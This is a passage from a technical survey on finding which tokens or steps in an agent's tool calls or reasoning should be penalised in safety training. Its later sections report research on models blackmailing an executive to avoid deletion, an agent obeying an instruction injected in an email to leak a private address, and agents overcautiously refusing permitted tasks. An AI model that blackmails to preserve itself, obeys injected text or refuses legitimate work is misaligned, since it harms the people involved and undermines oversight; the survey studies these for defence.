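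NTHR reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Deng and colleagues compute how strongly the average token in each correct answer supports the correct answers as a group, and take the lowest value. They multiply the penalty on tokens above it by $2|0.5-q|$, where $q$ is the share of correct answers to the question. This removes the penalty when half the answers are correct, but leaves 75% of it when one answer in eight fails and nearly all of it when failures are rarer. Developers training against rare accidents would do better to use $1-q$, which Deng and colleagues also tried, because it leaves 12.5% of the penalty when one answer in eight fails. Compared with the default, $1-q$ did better on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and worse on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B.

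To test the selection, Deng and colleagues made a single training update for each math question and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed. Removing the penalty from the selected tokens consistently improved the result, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only a little.

Full training with NTHR raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO in five settings. Solving one more of the 30 AIME problems accounts for 0.7 points of the smallest gain, so most of that gain could easily be luck. Reducing the penalty on every token in the wrong answers did worse than GRPO, at 40.0% against 41.1%. The scoring takes about 4% of the training time.

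Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, applied the same idea to DPO, with gradients from all layers of the network. To keep the computation manageable, they measure the gradients in a small set of extra weights attached to the model. For each token in a rejected answer, they take the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the preferred answer, and with the average gradient of all preferred answers in the dataset. The larger of the two is the score $s_t$, and the token's weight in the loss is

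$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_j|s_j|}\right)$$

There is no threshold, so every token receives part of the penalty. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, which keeps the weights between 0.27 and 0.73. If `data` had the highest possible weight in a 40-token call and every other token had the lowest, `data` would receive only 6.5% of the total.

The paper's examples suggest that the weights often fall on the right tokens. In one, the prompt asks for a list of drug combinations in JSON, a format that many tool calls also use, and forbids any other text. The rejected answer wraps the list in a code block. The marker that opens the block gets a high weight, while the closing marker, the brackets and the correctly copied drug names get low weights. In another example, the answer also uses a code block, but the prompt doesn't forbid it, and the opening marker gets a low weight.

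Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks. It averaged 42.0% with GAW-PO and 41.0% with DPO, but GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high. A better comparison is a setting that lets the model drift far from its starting point, where ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance.

| Weights on the rejected answer | Average, % | HumanEval+ (coding), % |
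| --- | --- | --- |
| From gradients (GAW-PO) | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| The same weight, 0.489, on every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random weights between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Halving the penalty everywhere prevented most of the collapse. The placement of the weights added another two points on average, and 13 points in coding, where good and bad answers share a lot of structure.

When two calls differ only in the directory, GAW-PO gives their shared tokens less weight in the rejected call than in the preferred one. Like cDPO, it therefore makes the shared opening `rm -rf /srv/app/` more likely. This keeps the syntax intact, but it may also make the agent more likely to delete files when it should list them first.

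The first-order approximation is more reliable for choosing which tokens a training update should spare than for finding dangerous ones. A training update is a small step, so gradients predict its immediate effect well. Replacing one token with another is a jump between distant embeddings, and the judge's score can change between them in ways the gradient doesn't predict.

### Cost and missing tests

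How much compute gradients save depends on the length of the text. This table gives the approximate compute in forward passes of the judge, counting a backward pass as two.

| Method | 40-token call | 1,000-token plan and call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One replacement per token | 40 | 1,000 |
| Ten replacements per token | 400 | 10,000 |
| Delta debugging, if one token is responsible | 11 | 20 |
| One gradient | 3 | 3 |
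| Integrated gradients with 20 points | 60 | 60 |

Testing each argument in a five-argument call takes only five real substitutions, so a gradient saves almost no computation and adds an approximation error. Integrated gradients take more computation than replacing every token in a short call. Gradients are more useful for long texts, or in training runs that score thousands of answers. DATC, for example, added 5.7% to 9.1% to the total computing time. Computing GAW-PO's scores took 63 hours on H200 processors, or about one second per pair. That is longer than the 40 hours for a training run, but the developers can reuse the scores in every later run.

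Many safety judges, such as TS-Guard, write an analysis before their verdict. The path in the command influences the analysis, which influences the verdict. A gradient of the verdict treats the written analysis as fixed, so it misses this indirect influence. If the analysis includes "this deletes customer records", the verdict may hardly depend directly on `data`. Grad2Reward avoids this in training by asking its judge for a verdict without an explanation.

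The Grad2Reward, P2T and DATC papers don't compare their gradient scores with real substitutions. The closest check is by Hu and colleagues, who used 100 batches to compare the gain DATC predicts when it treats every position separately with the gain they calculated from the actual change in the model's weights. The correlation was 0.62. But both gains are first-order estimates, so comparing them can't detect saturation or the error from a large jump.

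These papers don't test any of the five gradient methods on tool calls or with a safety judge. Their experiments cover math, code, chat, and medical and scientific questions, and Zhang and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work. *FACTOR*, a 2026 method that Hu and colleagues cite, divides the credit for an agent's action among its tokens, but it compares likelihoods instead of using a judge's gradient.

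Developers who have pairs of dangerous and safe calls can run the missing test with little compute. For each pair, they score both calls with the judge and compare the actual difference with the one the gradient predicts for that replacement. They should also check how often the token with the largest estimate is the one they changed. If the gradient does well on both checks, they can use it to pick a few candidates in a long text and confirm each with a real substitution. If it regularly gives `data` a score near zero, the candidates won't include the token that matters, and testing the others won't reveal it.

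## Tool calls in which no single token carries the danger

Substitution, rollouts and gradients all look for a token whose replacement lowers the danger. Some calls have no such token, and others have several.

Suppose an agent emails the payroll file to a client. Sending the client a meeting agenda would be safe, and so would sending the file to the company's own payroll office. The email does harm only because the recipient is external *and* the attachment is confidential. Another agent runs `rm -rf /srv/app/data /srv/app/uploads`, which deletes both the customer records and the users' files, and losing either directory would be a disaster.

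The developers can see what each part of a call contributes by combining parts of it with parts of a harmless version. The harmless email call sends the agenda to the payroll office, and the harmless command deletes `cache` and `tmp`.

| Parts taken from the agent's call | Danger of the email | Danger of the delete command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only the recipient, or only `data` | 0 | 1 |
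| Only the attachment, or only `uploads` | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The danger has a joint cause in the email and a redundant cause in the delete command. These results depend on which replacements are used. In the earlier delta debugging example, the recipient looked harmless because the original address and its replacement both belonged to the client.

### Four ways to divide the danger

Let $v(S)$ be the danger score when the parts in the set $S$ come from the agent's call and the others from the harmless version. Single substitution replaces one part of the agent's call with its harmless version and measures the drop in the score. For part 1, the drop is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})$, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for the email and 1 − 1 = 0 for the delete command. In each call, part 2 gets the same value as part 1.

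The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the participants. Here, the developers start from the harmless version, add the agent's parts one at a time, and record how much the danger rises at each step. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For $n$ parts, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

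where $N$ is the set of all parts. With two parts there are two orders, so each gets a weight of one half. In the email, the part that comes first adds 0 and the part that comes second adds 1. In the delete command, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. The average is one half in every case.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other factors that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one vote mattered. After a 6–5 win, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. Both parts of the email have $k=0$, so each has a responsibility of 1. In the delete command, `data` makes a difference only after `uploads` has changed, so $k=1$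 and its responsibility is 1/2.

The pairwise interaction measures how far the effect of two parts together differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$I = v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

This difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the email and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the delete command. When there are more than two parts, interaction indices average it over combinations of the remaining parts.

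| Measure | Recipient and attachment | `data` and `uploads` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single substitution | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Pairwise interaction | +1 for the pair | −1 for the pair |

If developers used single substitution as a token mask, the mask would put full weight on both parts of the email and leave the delete command without a penalty. Shapley values would put half weight on each part of both calls, so they wouldn't distinguish the email, which becomes safe when one part is corrected, from the delete command, which stays just as disastrous.

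Responsibility does distinguish them, but it gives the delete command the weaker penalty. If the command named ten protected directories, each would get a weight of only 1/10 under either responsibility or Shapley values. It makes more sense to use responsibility to count the parts that have to change together. A value of $1/(k+1)$ means there are $k+1$ such parts, so the mask should give all of them full weight.

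The interaction doesn't assign weights to single tokens, but its sign shows what kind of repair the call needs. If it is +1, correcting one part is enough, but if it is −1, both parts have to change. Real scores are less tidy. If a judge scores the loss of one directory at 0.9 and the loss of both at 1, single substitution gives each directory 0.1, each Shapley value is still 0.5, and the interaction is −0.8.

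### Why the but-for test fails

Single substitution is a form of the but-for test, which courts use to ask whether the harm would have occurred without the act. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, illustrate the test's weakness with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. If the fire needs both matches, removing either one saves the forest, so both pass the test. If one match is enough, removing either one changes nothing, so neither passes, even though the matches caused the fire.

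Their solution is to run the test under changed circumstances. If the other arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on this one's match. For the delete command, the developers would first replace `uploads` with `tmp` and then test `data`, which now determines whether the command is dangerous.

Halpern and Pearl restrict which circumstances may change so that their definition of causation handles cases like this one. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Their definition correctly excludes Billy's throw as a cause, even though his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

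This refinement is unhelpful for training. Suppose an agent deletes `/srv/app/data` and then runs another command to delete `/srv/app/data/customers`, which no longer exists. Like Billy's throw, the later command did no harm, but it would have if the developers had corrected only the earlier one, so the penalty should cover both.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a later definition that is better suited to a mask. It counts each match as a cause when the fire needs both, but only the pair as a cause when either is enough. In a tool call, a cause is then a minimal set of argument parts such that replacing them all prevents the harm. Either argument of the email is a cause by itself, while the two directories of the delete command are a cause only together.

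*What caused what?* (2017) proposes a rival account that gives the opposite answers. If both parts are necessary, the pair is the cause, and if one part is enough, either part is the cause. Like delta debugging, this account identifies what is sufficient for the harm. It is a reasonable way to explain a disaster, but a mask built on it would penalise only one of the two protected directories.

The same two parts can move from one category to the other when a threshold changes. In one of Halpern's examples, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, the cause is joint. If it takes 50, the cause is redundant, and if it takes 80, only the larger company makes a difference. The same would be true of an agent that exports two customer lists with 100 and 60 names under a rule that limits the size of exports. The developers should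 therefore recompute the mask whenever the rule changes.

### Masks for the email and the delete command

All four measures treat the recipient and the attachment alike, but the user's request shows which one was wrong. If the user asked the agent to send the client an agenda, the recipient was right and the attachment was wrong. Penalising both would train the agent to avoid writing to clients. If the user wanted the file sent to the payroll office, only the recipient should be penalised.

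The delete command needs full weight on both `data` and `uploads`. But the recorded command trains the agent to avoid `uploads` only after `data`, so an agent that has learned to start with `cache` may still add `uploads`.

The developers can handle this case by adding two half-corrected commands, `rm -rf /srv/app/cache /srv/app/uploads` with the weight on `uploads`, and `rm -rf /srv/app/data /srv/app/tmp` with the weight on `data`. Each contains exactly one token that determines the harm, so single substitution works on them too.

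Rollouts would miss `uploads` because they follow the order in which the agent writes. Disaster is already certain after `data`, so `uploads` can't raise the danger further. Gradients may miss both directories, as they do whenever the judge's score is saturated.

### A missing WHERE clause

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove accounts that nobody has used since 2020. The agent should write the SQL database command `DELETE FROM users WHERE last_login < '2020-01-01';`. Instead, it writes `DELETE FROM users;`, which removes every account.

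A diff marks nothing in the dangerous statement, as with the path that was missing `/cache`. Substitution picks the wrong token, `users`, because replacing it with the name of a disposable table makes the statement safe. The correct statement also deletes from `users`, so penalizing that token would teach the agent to avoid a table it has to edit.

Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar omission, a doctor who forgets to treat a patient. In their framework, the omission is a cause of the patient's illness as long as the model of the situation has a variable for the treatment. The hospital's 99 other doctors didn't treat the patient either, but their omissions count as causes only if the model has variables for them too.

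Parsing the SQL statement makes its condition available as a variable. The statement targets the `users` table with an empty condition, whereas the safe statement's condition contains a date. The agent also left out a backup, a row limit and many other things, but the missing condition is the omission to count because the safe statement has a condition.

The semicolon is the closest candidate for a penalty, because it ends the statement where `WHERE` should have come. Suppose that after `DELETE FROM users` the policy gives `;` a probability of 0.6, `WHERE` 0.35 and everything else 0.05. One step of size 1 with the unlikelihood loss lowers the semicolon to 0.34 and raises `WHERE` to 0.61. The lost probability goes mostly to `WHERE`, as it should, because `WHERE` was already the main alternative.

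This only teaches the agent to keep writing, though. It could continue with `WHERE true`, which also matches every account, so the developers should add the ordinary training loss on the whole correct condition. The agent could also leave out the semicolon, which SQL tools often accept. The argument's closing quotation mark then ends the statement, and a tokeniser may merge that mark with the bracket after it. A penalty on one of these tokens can move probability to another.

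The semicolon is also correct at the end of most other statements. Even `DELETE FROM session_cache;` may be what a user wants. The training data should include such cases with the ordinary loss on the semicolon, so that the agent doesn't start adding conditions to every deletion.

### The same command on two servers

The command `dropdb shop` deletes a database called `shop`. This is routine on a test server that the developers rebuild every night, but on the production server it destroys every customer's orders. The safe and the dangerous call are identical, so a diff between them is empty.

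The danger comes from the command and the server together, but the server's name is outside the call. A mask can only penalise what the agent wrote, which here is the command. Training only on accidents would therefore teach the agent to avoid the command everywhere, as it would with `data`, which is the wrong path on one server and the right one on another.

The developers should instead keep the call fixed and change the situation. They can take two records that differ only in the server, apply the unlikelihood loss to the command in production and the ordinary loss to the same command on the test server. If $p_{\text{prod}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$ are its probabilities in the two situations, the total is

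$$-\log(1-p_{\text{prod}})-\log p_{\text{test}}$$

A model that ignores the server assigns the same probability $p$ in both situations, so its lowest possible total is $2\log 2$, or about 1.39, at $p=0.5$. A model that uses the server's identity can bring the total close to zero, so the pair rewards the model for using that information.

The production examples also need a safe alternative, such as asking the user for confirmation. The server names should vary, since an agent that has learned only to look for `prod` in the name will fail on a production server called `db-07`.

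Sometimes nothing in the agent's context identifies the server. Chockler and Halpern treat this as a question of blame, which they define as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent knew beforehand. If the evidence indicated a 10% chance that it was a production server, the degree of blame for running the command is 0.1. But they also describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. A court may ask what the doctor would have known after checking the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, an agent that could have looked up the server's identity made its mistake when it didn't check, and the safe version should include that check.

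### Testing the same workflow with and without permission

*AgentBoundary* builds a benchmark from comparisons of this kind. Each family of tasks starts from an openly harmful task, with its tools and a simulated environment. A language model disguises the harmful task as routine work, writes an ordinary permitted task with a similar workflow, and then combines the two into a task that looks risky but is authorised. The benchmark therefore varies how risky a task looks separately from whether it is permitted. Human reviewers checked the construction of 2,787 families, and 97.0% to 99.7% passed, depending on the check.

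The experiments used 1,000 families, or 4,000 tasks, on 17 combinations of model and agent software. These are six of the results:

| Agent | Risky-looking, permitted tasks completed, % | Routine-looking, forbidden tasks handled safely, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
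| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2 | 66.4 |

When they failed a matched pair, 16 of the 17 agents most often handled the forbidden task correctly but not the permitted one. The cause is probably mostly caution rather than lack of skill, since the uncensored version of the two Qwen models completed 90.2% of the same permitted tasks. An agent trained only on accidents could easily become overcautious in the same way.

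*AgentBoundary* also tests a remedy in which a separate 14-billion-parameter model rewrites the agent's reasoning before each action, and the agent then writes the action again. The rewriting model is trained on examples of keeping sound reasoning, redirecting reasoning that leads to a forbidden action, and restarting permitted work that the agent had wrongly refused. Across ten agents, the share of risky-looking permitted tasks completed rose by 18.2 points on average, and safety on the routine-looking forbidden tasks rose by 5.4 points.

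Much of the gain in completion can be had with an untrained rewriter. With GPT-5.5, it raised completion from 28.7% to 46.7%, but lowered safety on the forbidden tasks from 99.5% to 87.6%. The trained rewriter raised completion to 57.8% and restored safety on those tasks to 99.5%. Even so, safety over all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

The rewriter doesn't change the agent's weights or have access to the arguments of its calls, so these results are only indirect evidence about token penalties. The families keep the workflow the same but not necessarily the exact call, so the developers would need stricter pairs to test a mask, like the two `dropdb` records.

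### Scoring groups of tokens

A fast judge can score every combination when a call is split into a few parts, since two parts have four combinations and five arguments have 32. The number doubles with each additional part, so exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for each token in a 40-token call.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation for Shapley values enough to use them in reinforcement learning. It divides a reward model's score for a text among its tokens, phrases or sentences. To score a subset of these units, it keeps them in place and fills the other positions with blanks. It arranges the units in a hierarchy and computes Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that includes or excludes outside groups as a whole. This reduces the number of subsets to score from exponential to quadratic in the number of units.

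Compared with a single reward at the end of the text, SCAR raised the average test reward from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and from 6.93 to 7.31 for following instructions. Language model judges chose its summaries in 61.2% of comparisons and its answers to instructions in 56.3%.

SCAR earned less reward per hour of computation than the low-compute method based on attention weights when its units were single tokens, but more when they were phrases. Khandoga and colleagues also masked whole spans to limit computation, because masking every token separately would have taken 200 to 500 passes per answer.

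Tool calls would require two changes. Blanks break a call's syntax, so developers should fill in the missing parts from the harmless version. They should also use the Shapley values directly, because SCAR's training step, like Grad2Reward's, counts later rewards towards earlier tokens. Suppose a harmful email's reward of −1 is split equally between the recipient and the attachment that follows. The training step would give the attachment −½ but the recipient the full −1, before subtracting the expected reward.

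Shapley values still can't distinguish the email from the delete command, so it is worth estimating interactions as well. For pairs, testing every combination is feasible. A 40-token call requires 821 scores: one for the original, 40 with one token replaced and 780 with two. Larger groups are harder because there are many more combinations to score.

*SPEX* (2025) avoids testing every group by assuming that only a few interactions are large. In a text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that people had labelled as relevant. That is close to finding a joint cause. But with 100 units and groups of up to five, the method needs about 20,000 passes through the model.

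Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reached similar accuracy with about a tenth as many model calls. They mask random subsets of the input, record the model's output, and train decision trees to predict the output from which parts were masked. They then read the interactions off the trees. This works because when a group of inputs interacts strongly in a language model, smaller subsets of that group usually have large effects too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets made by removing one unit from a strong interaction were also among the strongest effects. The email and the delete command both fit this pattern, since each part also changes the danger when averaged over the settings of the other.

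The table shows how the number of groups grows. The last column uses the largest budget in Butler and colleagues' main comparison, which is $8n\log_2 n$ masked inputs for $n$ units.

| Units | Pairs | Groups of five | Masked inputs for ProxySPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 arguments | 10 | 1 | 93 |
| 40 tokens | 780 | 658,008 | 1,703 |
| 1,000 tokens | 499,500 | 8.3 trillion | 79,726 |

For five arguments, scoring all 32 combinations is cheaper and exact.

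*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with ProxySHAP, which also fits decision trees but computes their interactions much faster and can correct for the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an older method. However, the correction is noisy. For Shapley interactions in groups of up to $k$ units, its variance can grow as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of samples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 units. Most calls are under that limit if the units are arguments, but not if they are tokens.

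For tool calls, these methods should also fill the masked positions from the harmless version, one complete argument at a time.

### When to penalise the whole argument or call

Sometimes the danger is spread across so many tokens that looking for specific ones isn't worth the effort. An email body may reveal a confidential merger over three paragraphs, and replacing any one sentence wouldn't make it safe. In that case, the whole body is the smallest useful target.

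For these calls, the choice of loss matters more than the choice of mask. In the earlier email example, the client was the right recipient. If the policy gives the client's address a probability of 0.9 and then gives the payroll file 0.5, the combination has probability $P = 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The developers can apply the unlikelihood loss to each token separately or to the combination, as $-\log(1-P)$. By the chain rule, the combined loss pushes each token down by $P(1-p_t)/(1-P)$.

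| Loss | Push on the recipient | Push on the attachment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikelihood on each token | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Unlikelihood on the combination | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| log p on each token | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Unlikelihood on each token penalises the correct recipient almost twice as hard as the wrong attachment. The other two losses penalise the attachment five times as hard as the recipient and barely affect nearly certain brackets and quotation marks. For a rare call, $P$ is tiny and the combined loss has almost no effect, so $\log p$ is the better choice. It needs a floor below which the penalty stops, along with an ordinary loss on the safe version. This loss also penalises unusual but harmless wording, so a narrower mask is still better when the developers can find one.

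Sometimes the agent shouldn't have made the call at all, for instance because it should have asked the user which accounts to delete. The penalty then belongs on the first token where the agent starts the call instead of the question, and the question should be trained with the ordinary loss. Penalising the call's arguments as well would mostly teach the agent to fill in the tool's fields badly when it does need them. If the call is harmful only because of what the agent did several steps earlier, the penalty has to extend beyond the call to those steps.

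## Blackmail and other unsafe actions prepared over many steps

An agent can blackmail someone by email with a single tool call, but it usually decides to do so in the reasoning it writes beforehand. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) measured how much each sentence of that reasoning contributes to the decision. It used a test scenario from Anthropic in which an agent reads a company's inbox and learns that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will delete the agent at 5 p.m. Other emails reveal that Johnson is having an affair he is desperate to keep secret. The agent can send emails, so it could threaten to expose him unless he cancels the deletion.

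Researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail for each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They cut each trace before every sentence in turn and let the model continue 100 times from each cut. A language model sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting deletion to explicit blackmail.

To score a sentence, they kept the continuations that began with a sentence of a different meaning. If $p_k$ is the share of outcomes in class $k$ when the original sentence is present, and $q_k$ is the share in these continuations, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

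$$D = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The score is zero if the sentence makes no difference. Like TokenUnlearn's score, it measures the size of a change but not its direction, so developers who want to build a mask from it would have to check the direction separately.

### When a deleted idea comes back

If developers delete a sentence that calls the affair useful leverage, the model may make the same point in other words two sentences later. The outcome then hardly changes, so the deleted sentence looks unimportant even though the blackmail depends on its content.

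Macar and colleagues therefore search each continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point and search again. They define the deleted sentence's resilience as the number of rounds it takes until no close match appears. Their corrected importance score uses only continuations without a close match.

All kinds of sentence looked about equally important without the correction, but with it, sentences that form a plan stood out, such as a proposal to email Johnson and threaten to expose the affair. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect. They disappeared after one to four rounds, the fewest of any kind in all four models, and their importance was 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a score of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about four percentage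 points in each outcome's probability.

The method itself partly explains the high score for plans, because a continuation without anything like a plan to threaten Johnson can hardly end in a threat. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because a model can blackmail Johnson whether or not it writes about survival. Adding sentences about self-preservation to the reasoning also had almost no effect. A person reviewing the trace might well mark "My primary goal is survival" as the most alarming sentence, but deleting it would barely reduce the rate of blackmail.

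The evidence comes from 80 traces of one scenario. Sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes a lot of compute, and for decisions about job applicants, Macar and colleagues used a design that needs less. They generated 500 traces for each version of an application, continued each trace once from every sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. The averages show which kinds of sentence affect the decision and in which direction, but not how a particular sentence affected a single run.

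### Hand-written and resampled thoughts

They also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Sentences written by hand, by another model or by the same model in a different context had little effect on how often the models blackmailed Johnson. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point in the trace worked much better, and some eliminated blackmail altogether.

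The table shows what happened immediately after a sentence was inserted in the blackmail scenario. It omits a third possibility, that the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Model ignored it, % | Model changed its plan, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 24.5 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 62.0 |
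| Resampled at the same position | 11.4 | 67.4 |

The models changed their plans almost as often after hand-written sentences, so the immediate reaction doesn't explain the difference in outcomes. A changed plan also isn't necessarily safer. In one trace, the hand-written question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" came while the model was thinking about Johnson's passcode, and the model responded by considering how to exploit the affair.

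Developers who want a safe version of a bad run should therefore let the agent write the new reasoning itself. A sentence the agent would never produce is a poor test of how a thought affects the agent's actions, and probably a poor training example too.

### Tracing an action back through its history

Resampling covers only text that the agent wrote, but an unsafe action may start with an email, a stored memory or a tool's output. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score the whole history without rollouts. They split it into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, such as a user message or a tool result, and add them to the model's context one at a time. If $a$ is the final action, the score of component $i$ is

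$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\ldots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\ldots,C_{i-1})$$

In one run, a user asks an agent to read the latest email about a project. The email contains an instruction to send the user's private address to an outsider, and the agent obeys. The email tool's output gets the highest score because the agent becomes much more likely to send the address once that output is in the context.

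Within a high-scoring component, the method scores each sentence $s$ by adding two quantities. One is the drop in the action's log-probability when $s$ is removed. The other is the log-probability given $s$ alone, minus the log-probability given the full context. The full context cancels in the sum, which leaves

$$\phi(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid \text{context without } s)$$

The score is therefore high if the sentence alone predicts the action better than everything else combined. In the email, the score identified the injected instruction.

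Qian and colleagues tested this on eight hand-built runs with Llama-3.1-70B. In 93.75% of cases, the top-scoring sentence was one that all five annotators had marked, compared with 81.25% when they removed each sentence in turn. Those percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, a difference of only two cases. The test covers only the second stage, choosing a sentence within a component.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) test the first stage on a much larger scale in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. Their benchmark has 1,351 agent runs, 532 of which end in an unsafe action. Each run is labelled with the component that was the main cause, which may be a user instruction, a stored memory or the description of a skill that the agent can load. They compared Qian and colleagues' step-by-step score with a leave-one-out score, which removes one component from the complete history and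 measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Position of the cause | Unsafe actions | Step-by-step, % | Leave-one-out, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately before the action | 189 | 41.3 | 85.2 |
| Further back | 342 | 30.1 | 36.8 |
| All | 531 | 34.1 | 54.1 |

In 35.6% of these runs, the cause was the component immediately before the action. Always naming that component would therefore have found the cause slightly more often than the step-by-step score did. Leave-one-out is more useful, but it found fewer than 40% of the more distant causes.

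Some runs also have labels for intermediate steps. In one run, a user builds up a pretext over several messages before making a request that leads the agent to access credentials. Leave-one-out ranked 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out an unsafe action among its top three, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that prepared for it. Language models drafted and checked the labels with some human review, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

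The tokens that make an action dangerous, even when correctly identified, may not be ones that a penalty can target. The agent didn't write the injected email or the user's pretext, so a loss on its output can't make either less likely. The nearest target is the agent's first response to that text, such as a plan to follow the email's instruction.

### Choosing the step

The developers could penalise the blackmail email, or the first unsafe step, or every step that made blackmail more likely. The email is the easiest to find, but it may come too late in the run for penalising it to correct what went wrong.

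Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested whether changing one step could rescue 62 failed office tasks that averaged 66 steps. A diagnosing model chose a step and wrote a replacement action. They restored the simulated office to its state before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue from there in five separate runs. To control for lucky recoveries, they repeated this with the agent's original action and subtracted its success rate. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points. When they forced a strong model to choose the last step, its result fell by 17.1 points.

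Repairs of this kind also don't always exist, or at least diagnosing models can't always find them. For five of the failures, none of the 13 models found a repair. *CausalFlow* (2026), which changes one step and re-runs what follows, found a confirmed repair for 42.7% of failed runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone turns failure into success, and allows that a run may have no such step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility when several steps interact.

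Finding the decisive step by reading the run is also difficult. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) describes a diagnostic agent that hides irrelevant tool output and retrieves it when needed. On 102 failed coding tasks, the agent identified the exact step in 52.0% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the best existing methods, and came within three steps in 65.7%. To check the labels, the annotators corrected the labelled step in 30 of the runs, and all 30 then succeeded. But Wang and colleagues had excluded runs that failed more than one test, because a single decisive step was hard to identify in them, so the agent would probably perform worse on unselected failures.

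These studies look at failed tasks, and their definition must change to apply to dangerous actions. An agent can prevent nearly any harm by refusing to start, so the earliest step whose replacement prevents the harm is usually the first one. The replacement should therefore also leave a way to finish the task, as a benign variant does.

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses this stricter requirement to train simulated household robots. When a robot breaks a safety rule, a critic model finds the step responsible. The simulator returns to that step, and the robot chooses again with the critic's advice. Lee and colleagues then delete the advice from the context and train the robot with DPO to prefer the new action over the old one. The robot wrote both actions, and with the advice deleted, both follow the same context.

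They compared this with preference training on whole runs and with imitation of safe behaviour. The table shows the percentage of tasks the robot completed safely.

| Training | Original setting | Distracting object added | Target object changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| DPO on whole runs | 0 | 11.8 | 7.5 |
| DPO on whole runs that both complete the task | 0 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
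| Imitation of safe behaviour | 21.9 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| *SafeBranch* | 28.1 | 35.5 | 46.9 |

In one task, the robot had to put a peach on a dirty plate, which it should have wiped first. After DPO on whole runs, it skipped the wiping. After imitation training, it wiped the plate but then kept trying to place the peach without ever finishing. After training with *SafeBranch*, it did both steps and stopped.

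Training on pairs at a single step clearly worked better than training on pairs of whole runs, but imitation accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained robot. In the original setting, *SafeBranch* completed nine of 32 tasks safely and imitation completed seven. Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of each model to report. *SafeBranch* also lowered task completion, safe or unsafe, by 6 to 11 points compared with no training.

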